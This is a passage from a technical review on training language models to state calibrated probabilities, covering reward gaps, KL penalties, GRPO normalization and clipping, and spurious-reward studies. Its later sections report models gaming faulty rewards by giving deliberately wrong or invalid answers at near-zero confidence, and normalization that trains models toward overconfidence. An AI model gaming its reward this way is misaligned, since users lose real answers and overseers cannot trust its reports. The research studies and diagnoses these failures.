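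With more answers, the learning rate may have to be lower still. Baudry and colleagues conjecture that with K answers the threshold is about 2Δ/K. In a simulation with ten answers and a gap of 0.1, 30% of runs at a learning rate of 0.5 had failed after 20,000 steps. Lattimore's case of two good answers among much worse ones needs a rate of about Δ². Since the drift is proportional to the learning rate times the gap, by a rough calculation training takes 1/Δ³ steps instead of 1/Δ². For a gap of 0.01, that is a million steps instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants. His simulations suggest that the problem disappears when there are only three answers.

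A similar ratio of gap to spread appears in GRPO when a grader accepts or rejects each answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the difference in average advantage between right and wrong answers is J/σ. Here J is the reward gap, which is the grader's acceptance rate for right answers minus its rate for wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is zero, more samples do not help.

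### Why small misreports are hard to train away

Because a misreport of size d costs only d² under the Brier reward, the pull toward the truth weakens as the report approaches it.

How much this slows learning depends on whether the learner can compare reports on the same event. If it scores each report on different events, the luck of those events swamps the small gap. If it scores both reports on the same event, most of the luck cancels. For a truthful report of p and a report of p + d, the difference in reward is

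2d(y − p) − d²,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This difference has a variance of 4d² · p(1 − p), so dividing by the squared gap gives 4p(1 − p)/d² events. The table applies both methods to an event with a 70% chance and shows how many events it takes for the gap to equal one standard deviation.

| Report compared with 0.7 | Reward gap | Different events, number per report | Same events |
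|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 1,100 | 84 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 14,000 | 340 |
| 0.71 | 0.0001 | 7 million | 8,400 |

The last column can be interpreted in terms of estimating a frequency. Over a series of similar events, a report of 0.8 outscores 0.7 only if more than 75% of them happen. Comparing the two rewards therefore means estimating that frequency closely enough to tell whether it is above or below 75%. A few dozen events are enough to detect gross overclaiming, but detecting small calibration errors takes thousands, even with the better method.

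Larger rewards do not reduce the amount of training needed, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both the gap and the standard deviation by ten. Switching to another smooth proper scoring rule does not help either. For small misreports, the switch only multiplies the difference in reward by a constant that depends on p, and this constant cancels when the variance is divided by the squared gap.

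The choice of scoring rule does matter when the forecaster has to pay for accuracy. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) imagine an expert who must predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can flip it today at a fixed cost per flip. The expert stops when another flip would cost more than the expected improvement in the score. They define an index for each proper rule that measures the size of the expert's remaining error.

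### Flat payoffs in economics

Economists have argued over small reward gaps in experiments on first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Participants persistently bid more than theory predicts for risk-neutral bidders, and the experimenters concluded that the participants were risk-averse.

Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that the experimenters had measured how far bids were from the prediction instead of how much expected money the bidders lost. He argued that the evidence was too weak to reject the simple theory when judged by expected losses. Economists call this the flat-maximum critique because a graph of expected payoff against the bid is nearly flat around its peak.

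Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in a comment also titled *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, replied that the losses were larger than Harrison's figures suggested, because he had used median bids, which rarely win and so have little effect on expected payoffs. In one series of experiments, participants earned $22.48 on average, while risk-neutral bidding would have earned $48.42. Other experiments multiplied the payoffs by up to 20, and participants still overbid. This is good evidence that flat payoffs did not cause the overbidding.

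Cox and colleagues also pointed out that standard theory expects people to maximize "however flat is the payoff hill". If flatness changes what people do, they must care about something besides the payment, such as effort. A gradient learner has no competing motive, but flatness still slows it down because it has to find the peak from noisy samples.

Experiments on reporting beliefs give another reason not to assume that a rule that rewards truthfulness will produce truthful behavior. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested the binarized scoring rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. This rule pays in chances of winning a prize, so attitudes to risk should not matter. Participants who received information about the incentives misreported their beliefs more often than those who did not.

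### Rational proofs

In computational complexity theory, the reward gap can be too small for any practical learner to detect. In a rational proof, introduced by Azar and Micali in 2012, a verifier with little computing power pays a powerful prover for the answer to a hard question, and the correct answer earns the highest payment on average.

One such question is how many settings of n yes-or-no variables satisfy a logical formula. The prover states the fraction that do. The verifier tries one setting at random and gives the prover a Brier reward, treating the stated fraction as the probability that the setting satisfies the formula. The correct fraction earns the highest expected reward, but with 20 variables there are about a million settings, so a count that is off by one lowers the expected reward by about a trillionth of a point. A learner could need about a trillion trials to notice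 the error, although it could find the exact count by checking all million settings.

*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) warns that a prover facing a very small loss may "get lazy" and return a default answer. It therefore measures the utility gap, the payment a prover loses by misleading the verifier. Every protocol of the kind it studies has some gap, but the guaranteed minimum may be exponentially small. The provers may lose little for minor false statements, provided they lose a lot for misleading the verifier about the final answer.

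*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) defines a protocol as having a γ(n) utility gap if, for every input of length n, a wrong answer reduces the provers' earnings by more than 1/γ(n) compared with their best strategy. If γ(n) grows slowly, the penalty for a wrong answer remains substantial even on long inputs. A budget for the total expected payment accompanies the definition, because a designer could otherwise widen any gap by increasing all the payments.

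A designer of forecasting rewards can enforce a minimum gap in a similar way, by allowing only reports in steps of 0.1. For an event with a 70% chance, any misreport then lowers the expected reward by at least 0.01. However, reports become less precise, and an event with a 75% chance has two equally good reports, 0.7 and 0.8.

### How a KL penalty limits truthfulness without any noise

Even without noise, a KL penalty of weight β can keep a model from becoming fully truthful, because the optimal policy only multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(Δ/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy behind this rule by maximizing

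Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where π₀ is the starting policy. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, gives

log π(a) = log π₀(a) + r(a)/β + constant.

Subtracting the equation for one answer from the equation for another gives the rule. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to say 0.7, which is true, or 0.9. The reward gap is 0.04, so with β = 0.05 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the true answer by exp(0.8), or about 2.2, and tells the truth only about 69% of the time. The formula contains average rewards but no variances, so neither longer training nor less noisy rewards would raise that figure.

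When the model can report any probability, the optimum under the Brier reward is the starting distribution multiplied by a bell curve centered on the true probability, with a standard deviation of √(β/2). At β = 0.05, that standard deviation is about 0.16, so even a model with no initial preference would scatter its reports widely. If the true probability is 0.7, a model whose reports start centered on 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05 would end up centered on about 0.88 at β = 0.05 and about 0.73 at β = 0.001.

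Larger rewards do reduce the effect of the penalty. Multiplying all rewards by 50 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 50. Noise calls for a different remedy, which is more samples.

A smaller β can also make the model's outputs less diverse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the model cannot exactly represent the ideal policy, a very small penalty makes it concentrate on a few acceptable outputs. Learning to repeat one valid answer is much easier for a language model than removing only the invalid answers while keeping the starting model's full variety. This prediction is qualitative and concerns lost diversity, not false answers.

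### Reducing variance without changing the average

Developers can reduce variance without changing which answer the reward favors. Rare, large fines raise the variance while keeping the average the same. The next table shows how many events a learner needs before drift equals noise under ordinary policy gradient, when the learner is equally likely to report 0.7 or 0.8 for the 70% event.

| Method | Events | Sampled answers |
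|---|---|---|
| One answer per event, no baseline | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| One answer per event, average reward as baseline | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Two answers per event, each the other's baseline | 170 | 340 |
| Unlimited answers per event | 85 | Unlimited |

Without a baseline, most of the noise comes from the size of the rewards. Both reports earn nearly 0.8 on average, so almost every sample produces a large step in favor of whichever report the learner chose. Subtracting the average reward removes most of that movement. Baudry and colleagues show that the safe learning rate rises as the average squared reward falls, so subtracting the average also permits a higher rate. However, estimating the baseline requires either a second network or additional answers.

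A baseline taken from other answers to the same question also cancels luck that the answers share. With two answers, for example, if the event happens, both answers' rewards rise, and only the difference between them affects the update. This adds no bias as long as the answer cannot influence the event, for instance by helping to bring about what it predicts.

Larger groups soon stop helping, however. In this example, going from two answers per event to an unlimited number only halves the events needed. The remaining noise comes from the events themselves, so a developer with spare computing power would do better to add new questions than to sample many more answers to each existing one.

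When the noise comes from the grader, developers can grade each answer several times and average the verdicts. If the rewards of ±1 in the earlier example came from such a grader, averaging four independent verdicts would reduce the 400 steps to about 100. The total number of verdicts would stay the same, but the model would write fewer answers. Repeated grading does not remove mistakes that the grader makes every time, and it can't help when the noise comes from an event that happens only once.

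## How normalizing and clipping rewards bias the update

Training algorithms often divide rewards by their spread, cap extreme values, and limit how far one batch of answers can move the model. Unlike subtracting a baseline, these steps can bias the update because they are nonlinear. Applying them to each random reward and then averaging gives a different result from applying them to the average reward. The update can then favor an untruthful answer even though a truthful one has the highest expected reward.

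### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

When GRPO trains a forecaster, it scores a group of reports against the same outcome, then normalizes the scores. Dividing every advantage in the group by the same positive number doesn't change which reports gain and which lose. But the divisor depends on whether the event happened, so the update is biased when averaged over outcomes.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half the reports in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.99. Under the logarithmic score, the numbers are these:

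| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Score for 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
| Advantage of 0.99, mean subtracted | +0.17 | −1.70 | −0.39 |
| Advantage of 0.99, also divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without normalization, the overconfident report's average advantage would be negative, because it gains a little when the event happens and loses about ten times as much when it doesn't. But with only two reports in equal numbers, each score lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, whatever the outcome, so normalization gives the higher score an advantage of 1 and the lower score −1. The report of 0.99 scores higher seven times in ten, so its average advantage is 0.4. With unequal numbers, the advantages are no longer 1 and −1, but each report's advantage still has the same size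 for both outcomes, so the overconfident report's average stays positive.

Bereket and Leskovec derived a general formula. Let r(q, 1) be the reward for a report of q if the event happens and r(q, 0) the reward if it doesn't, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the model's average rewards in those two cases. If the true probability is p, the true advantage of the report is

A(q) = p · [r(q, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p) · [r(q, 0) − μ₀].

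Subtracting the mean of a group of G reports gives (G − 1)/G times this value on average. Dividing by the standard deviation as well gives approximately

p · [r(q, 1) − μ₁] / σ₁ + (1 − p) · [r(q, 0) − μ₀] / σ₀,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the average standard deviations of a group's rewards when the event happens and when it doesn't. The approximation assumes large groups and ignores the dependence between a group's mean and its standard deviation.

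Up to a constant factor, this is the correct advantage for a different event, whose odds are the true odds multiplied by σ₀/σ₁. In the example, σ₀ is 1.70 and σ₁ is 0.17, so odds of 7 to 3 become about 23 to 1. The update trains the model as if the event had a 96% chance.

If the model's reports initially cover the scale evenly, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and there is no bias. As the reports concentrate above 0.5, σ₀ grows larger than σ₁, and failed forecasts get less weight in the update. Bereket and Leskovec simulated this for a 70% event with groups of 1,000 reports. Normalized advantages were nearly correct when the reports were evenly spread. They were too high for overconfident reports once the model concentrated near the truth, and higher still once the model itself was overconfident, so the update pushes an overconfident model further toward overconfidence.

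When the reports in a group lie close together, the score is nearly a straight-line function of the report, rising if the event happens and falling if it doesn't. After normalization, a report k standard deviations above the group's mean gets an advantage of +k if the event happens and −k if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the average advantage is (2p − 1)k. For any event more likely than not, higher reports therefore get a larger average advantage, even if the whole group is already far above p, so the reports should climb to the top of the scale. For events less likely than not, they should sink to the bottom.

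### Overconfidence in two experiments

Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a small synthetic task. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own chance of a yes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "language model" could report any whole percentage from 1% to 99% as the chance of a yes, and it had one adjustable parameter for each combination of category and report. They rewarded each report with its logarithmic score against a single random answer. After training with GRPO, the model reported 99% for categories with a true chance above one half and 1% for the others.

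The second experiment, the gene task, used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The data came from a study that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. The model read the name of one gene and a list of 15 others that characterize some trait of the cell. It then stated the chance, from 1% to 99%, that reducing the first gene's activity would strongly affect that trait. Training used four answers per question and 16 passes through the data. The test questions were about genes the model had not seen in training.

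| Algorithm | Synthetic: calibration error | Synthetic: ranking | Synthetic: accuracy | CRISPR: calibration error | CRISPR: ranking | CRISPR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without normalization | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

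Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Ranking is the chance that the model gives a random yes-case a higher probability than a random no-case. Removing one division from GRPO lowered its calibration error to the level of the other two algorithms.

Accuracy depends only on whether a report is on the right side of one half, so it hardly changed. A developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that the model had stopped reporting its uncertainty. But ranking got worse, because a model that reports 99% for both a 60% event and a 90% event no longer distinguishes them.

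The CRISPR comparison somewhat overstates how badly GRPO has to perform. For the other three algorithms, the researchers used the model version with the best validation reward, which came late in training. They tested GRPO at the same point to see where it would settle, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. Stopping GRPO early might have given a smaller error.

### Other scoring rules and later results

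Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias for the Brier reward by calculating the normalized advantages, without training a model. They expected the bias under strictly proper scoring rules generally but did not prove it. The straight-line calculation above supports their expectation because it applies to any smooth score that rises with the report when the event happens and falls when it doesn't.

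Normalization's effect is harder to predict for events with more than two possible outcomes. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language-model agents to forecast events, shows that normalization divides the weight of each outcome by the spread of scores under that outcome. The model's target equals the true distribution only if all these spreads are equal. Otherwise the target may be too sharp or too flat, or may shift probability from one outcome to another. *AlphaBet* therefore omits normalization.

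The effect of normalization also depends on group size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per question, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. In larger groups, the distortion varies irregularly with group size. When the reward included a bonus for diverse answers, normalization shifted the mixture of answers at which training settles by up to 0.19. Models with 9 billion parameters settled within 0.01 of the calculated mixtures. On a set of opinion-survey questions, however, normalization made little difference.

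This bias comes from luck that all the answers in a group share. If each answer has a fixed reward, as when a flawless grader checks a sum, the better answer still has the higher average advantage after normalization. Normalization does change how much weight each question gets, depending on its difficulty. Bereket and Leskovec cite Liu and colleagues, who proposed removing the division in 2025 for this reason.

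Normalization can also undo a designer's correction for a noisy grader. The corrected rewards of 4/3 and −1/3 from the earlier example produce the same normalized advantages as uncorrected rewards of 1 and 0. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, that developers must therefore apply such corrections after normalization. For the same reason, multiplying all rewards by 50 does not offset a KL penalty under standard GRPO, and normalization removes much of a large penalty for a lie found in a rare audit.

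### How clipping biases an update

PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on the same batch of answers. After the first step, the model differs from the one that wrote those answers, and further steps could carry it too far. Both algorithms therefore track the ratio

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

for every token, a word or part of a word, in each answer. With a typical limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20% less likely. This is clipping. If the algorithm takes only one step per batch, every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect.

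If a coin flip decides each reward, the advantages average zero for every answer, and so does the update without clipping. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that clipping makes the average update nonzero. While the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2, the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel on average. Above 1.2, clipping removes the updates that would raise the probability, so the average update lowers it. Below 0.8, clipping removes the updates that would lower the probability, so the average update raises it.

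These two effects are not symmetric for tokens the model already favors. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before the downward push applied, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it upward. For a token at 0.02, the downward push applies at 0.024. Shao and colleagues concluded that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to write, even if the rewards contain no information.

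Clipping did no such harm in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. All their CRISPR runs used it, and in the synthetic task they tried both the usual limit of 0.2 and a much stricter 0.001. Under both limits, the calibration error stayed at 0.239 for GRPO and below 0.01 for the other algorithms. But their rewards contained information about the right report, and the effect of clipping should be easiest to see when the rewards contain none.

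### Gains from coin-flip rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model initially solved 49.4% of them. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points when correct answers were rewarded, by 24.1 when only answers matching a wrong label were rewarded, and by 21.4 when rewards were given by coin flip. Accuracy also rose when the chance of a random reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, but did not change when the chance was zero.

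Much of the improvement came from a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training.

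Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this advantage, mostly stagnated or got worse under random rewards. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its solutions in ordinary language. An update that strengthens existing habits would make it less accurate. Even for the Qwen model, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on the 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Those problems were written after the model's training data ended.

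### The rival explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, because the rewards no longer produced reliable improvement when they disabled it. Their evidence was mixed, though. Two of their three ways of disabling clipping also cut the number of gradient steps eightfold, which could itself explain why little changed. When they removed clipping from the code instead, results varied widely between runs, and some runs still reached high scores.

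Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the improvement to the benchmark. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these truncated problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate was zero. Its training data had evidently included MATH-500 problems, so random updates might only have helped it retrieve memorized answers.

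Wu and colleagues tested this on newly generated arithmetic problems of five and ten steps. Correct rewards, which were higher for closer answers, steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. Clipping could still play a role. Wu and colleagues suggest that it favors memorized answers because the model already gives them a high probability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds evidence for memorization by identifying layers in Qwen models through which training on spurious rewards appears to switch the models from reasoning to recall.

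The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, which wraps each question in standard markers, considerably reduced the untrained Qwen model's accuracy. Some of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several studies, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and argue that training should at least beat the scores that better prompting achieves without training.

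Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that neither clipping nor contamination is a sufficient explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence against clipping than it looks, because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards. If a correction 17 times smaller always pointed the same way, its total would match the accumulated noise after about 300 updates.

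The experiments are more convincing. Random rewards often improved the Qwen model without clipping, and sometimes made it worse with clipping. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps without clipping. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its performance collapsed, so clipping still served its original purpose of keeping training stable.

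Chen and colleagues propose that whether a model benefits depends on how strong it is. If a model gets most answers in a group right, there are few wrong answers that a coin flip could reward. With c correct answers in a group of G, they measure the expected damage, compared with correct rewards, as c(G − c)/G, which shrinks as c approaches G. This helps explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but not why they improve, because correct answers still get an average advantage of zero.

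### Where the dispute stands in 2026

In their original abstract, Shao and colleagues left the mechanism behind the gains to future work. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to clipping and add that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability.

The most recent experiments suggest that none of the three explanations is complete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on newly generated arithmetic problems. Starting from a version that solved 13.5% of the test problems, eight runs with random rewards gained an average of 26.8 points, which memorized answers can't explain. But four runs produced most of that gain, and across twelve versions from the same phase of the model's development, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8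 points.

Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 and the earlier version 0.6. Both versions received the same rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance cannot explain the difference between them.

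In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a math problem, scores on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% in some runs. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that random updates can, by chance, strengthen a skill the model has but rarely uses, if the prompt brings it out.

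Gupta and Joshi call the question open, noting that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Because results vary so much between runs, a random walk from a favorable starting point is at least as plausible an explanation as a steady bias from clipping. In either case, the models did not learn from the random rewards which answers were true. Mao and colleagues prove that using any other answer key would not change the distribution of such training runs. A rise in accuracy therefore does not show that a model learned from its reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend including random rewards as a control, testing more than one family of models, and using benchmarks newer than the models.

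### Reward caps, gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers

Some developers clip rewards to keep rare extreme values from destabilizing training, but this biases the reward itself. Suppose a designer clips the logarithmic score at a minimum of −2. For the 70% event, the truthful report still earns −0.611 on average, but a report of 99% now earns −0.607, so the reward favors overconfidence. Limiting the reports instead of the rewards avoids this problem. Bereket and Leskovec allowed only reports from 1% to 99%, which keeps the score above −4.61, and the truthful report still scores best on average for any event whose probability is in that range.

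Gradient clipping, which is separate from PPO's clipping, shortens any update longer than a set limit. In the example of 0.7 against 0.99, the steps toward the truth are rare but about ten times as long as the others. If each update used a single event, a limit below about a quarter of the longer step would reverse the average direction. An update based on hundreds of events is much safer, because most of the noise averages out before the limit applies. If the limit is so low that every update exceeds it, gradient clipping becomes the normalized policy gradient, which can settle permanently on a worse answer.

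GRPO also biases the update by dividing by the length of the answer. Bereket and Leskovec left this step out of their language-model experiments because Liu and colleagues had found that it makes answers longer.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which is widely used for language models, divide a running average of each parameter's gradients by a running measure of their size. This resembles GRPO's normalization, but with the usual settings the measure covers roughly the last thousand steps, so a single outcome barely changes it. The division then acts almost like a fixed learning rate for each parameter. If the measure covered far fewer steps, a rare large gradient would increase its own divisor and count for less, as failed forecasts do in GRPO.

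There is little direct evidence on how these last steps affect truthfulness. Bereket and Leskovec varied normalization and PPO's clipping but not the optimizer, though their well-calibrated CRISPR models had a calibration error of no more than 0.04 with the optimizer settings they used.

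## Language models trained to state probabilities with proper scoring rules

Language models trained with a proper scoring rule usually become much better calibrated on questions like those in their training data. In most of these experiments, the model answers a factual question and states its confidence, and the reward depends on whether the answer was right. In others, it forecasts a real event that happens only once.

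### Scoring confidence alone

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic score to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The reward scored this confidence against whether the answer was right. They kept the corresponding probability slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the reward stayed finite. They treated each answer as fixed and used PPO to train only the rating.

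Before training, the model mostly gave confidence ratings of 8 or higher, although only 63% of its answers were right. Training cut its calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its score for ranking right answers above wrong ones from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%. The same method cut calibration error by a smaller proportion in other models, from 0.533 to 0.148 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.321 to 0.092 in Gemma-2-9B.

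A separate classifier that took the Llama model's internal activations as input reached a calibration error of 0.019 and a ranking score of 0.82. Much of the information needed for a calibrated rating was therefore already in the model, and training taught the model to include it in its output.

When a model chooses from a fixed list of options, its own probability for the chosen option can serve as the stated confidence. In *SanSi* (2026), the model samples option k with probability p(k) and earns d(k) − p(k), where d(k) is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The average update is

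Σ p(k) · (d(k) − p(k)) · ∇ log p(k) = Σ (d(k) − p(k)) · ∇p(k) = −½ ∇ Σ (p(k) − d(k))²,

so it reduces the Brier score. Over three runs, this training gave calibration errors of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training. Accuracy was about 72% either way, so the noise from sampling did little harm here.

### Why accuracy needs its own reward

If training can change the answers as well as the confidence, a proper scoring rule alone is a bad reward. A model can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score as the only reward for a model that had been answering 63% of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

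Their own method adds a point for a right answer:

R = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. Take an answer with probability p of being right. The extra point does not depend on c, so the best confidence is still p. With c = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

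The same argument gives a test for other rules. Let f(c) be the total reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model that is right with probability p gets an average reward of p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p). Because honest confidence already maximizes the average reward, a small change in c has no first-order effect, and the average changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Accuracy therefore always helps if a right answer never gets less reward than a wrong one with the same confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that designers only need to check this at confidences near zero, where the difference is smallest.

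Under the reward that Damani and colleagues use, a correct answer earns 2c more than a wrong answer given with the same confidence c, so the difference is never negative. If the reward is instead one point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score, the difference is 1 + log(c/(1 − c)), which is negative when c is below about 27%. Giving more than one point for a correct answer lowers that threshold but cannot remove it, because the logarithm has no lower bound. The table shows the average reward an honest model earns.

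| Chance of being right | Brier alone | 1 point + Brier | 1 point + twice Brier | 1 point + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic version, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.07 on average by trying, but almost nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero. Trying scores better only when the chance of being right is above 65%. Doubling the Brier term causes the same problem below 50%, so a bounded rule can also fail if its weight is too large. Designers can repair the logarithmic version by limiting the confidences a model can state and reducing the weight of the score. If the lowest allowed confidence is 1/203, a weight of about 0.19 is small enough.

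### Deliberately wrong answers in practice

Damani and colleagues tested the prediction on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and was asked to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic version of the reward, it gave an invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier version, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02.

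Tan and colleagues found the same behavior on ordinary questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several passages, after removing two passages at random from each question. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 point + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
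| 1 point + twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 point + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 point + 0.19 × log | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The two faulty rewards reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on hard questions, as the theory predicts. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both reduced it to almost zero. Some answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is accurate, but the model no longer produced real answers to those problems.

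A faulty reward does not always have this effect. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on similar HotpotQA data with a reward of one point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score, and it still answered 59.5% of questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. They suspect the outcome depends on the data and model size. Also, training can reinforce the trick only if the model happens to sample it.

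### Training answers and confidence together or apart

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for one pass over 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They used GRPO without standard-deviation normalization or a KL penalty, and sampled 32 answers per question. The calibration error was 0.53 before training. Rewarding only correctness lowered it to 0.37, and adding the Brier term lowered it to 0.03. Accuracy was 63.0% without the term and 62.1% with it. On mathematics, the term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy at about 73%.

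The models trained with the Brier term also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward mattered more than the analysis. Asking the model trained only on correctness to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model had an error of only 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a larger loss of accuracy with the same kind of reward. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, adding the Brier term reduced accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 40.0% to 32.8%, while the calibration error fell from 0.515 to 0.224. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by only about one point.

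They attribute the loss to conflicting gradients. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by giving more of the answers it is less sure of, which are wrong more often. However, their proof compares average confidence with average accuracy and treats accuracy as fixed, whereas Damani and colleagues score each answer separately. For any answer with a confidence above 50%, the Brier term is higher if the answer is right, so it also pushes an overconfident model toward accuracy. The proof therefore does not explain the loss under Damani and colleagues' reward.

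Ma and colleagues instead propose training the answer and the stated confidence separately. Correctness affects only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a second reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence. This second reward is the negative distance between the confidence and a target, which mixes the correctness of the answer with the share of right answers among eight attempts. That share is much less noisy than a single result. With separate training, average accuracy was 60.8% and calibration error was 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 with joint training.

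Absolute distance is not a proper scoring rule, though. Suppose 70% of answers are right, the model cannot tell which, and the target gives equal weight to both parts. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the model gets the most reward by always stating 0.85. The method's good calibration must come partly from the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or from training that stops short of the optimum.

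Damani and colleagues also took a model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08, but its ranking score was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 when they trained everything together. They suggest that the earlier training had left too little variety in the model's outputs.

### Forecasting events that happen once

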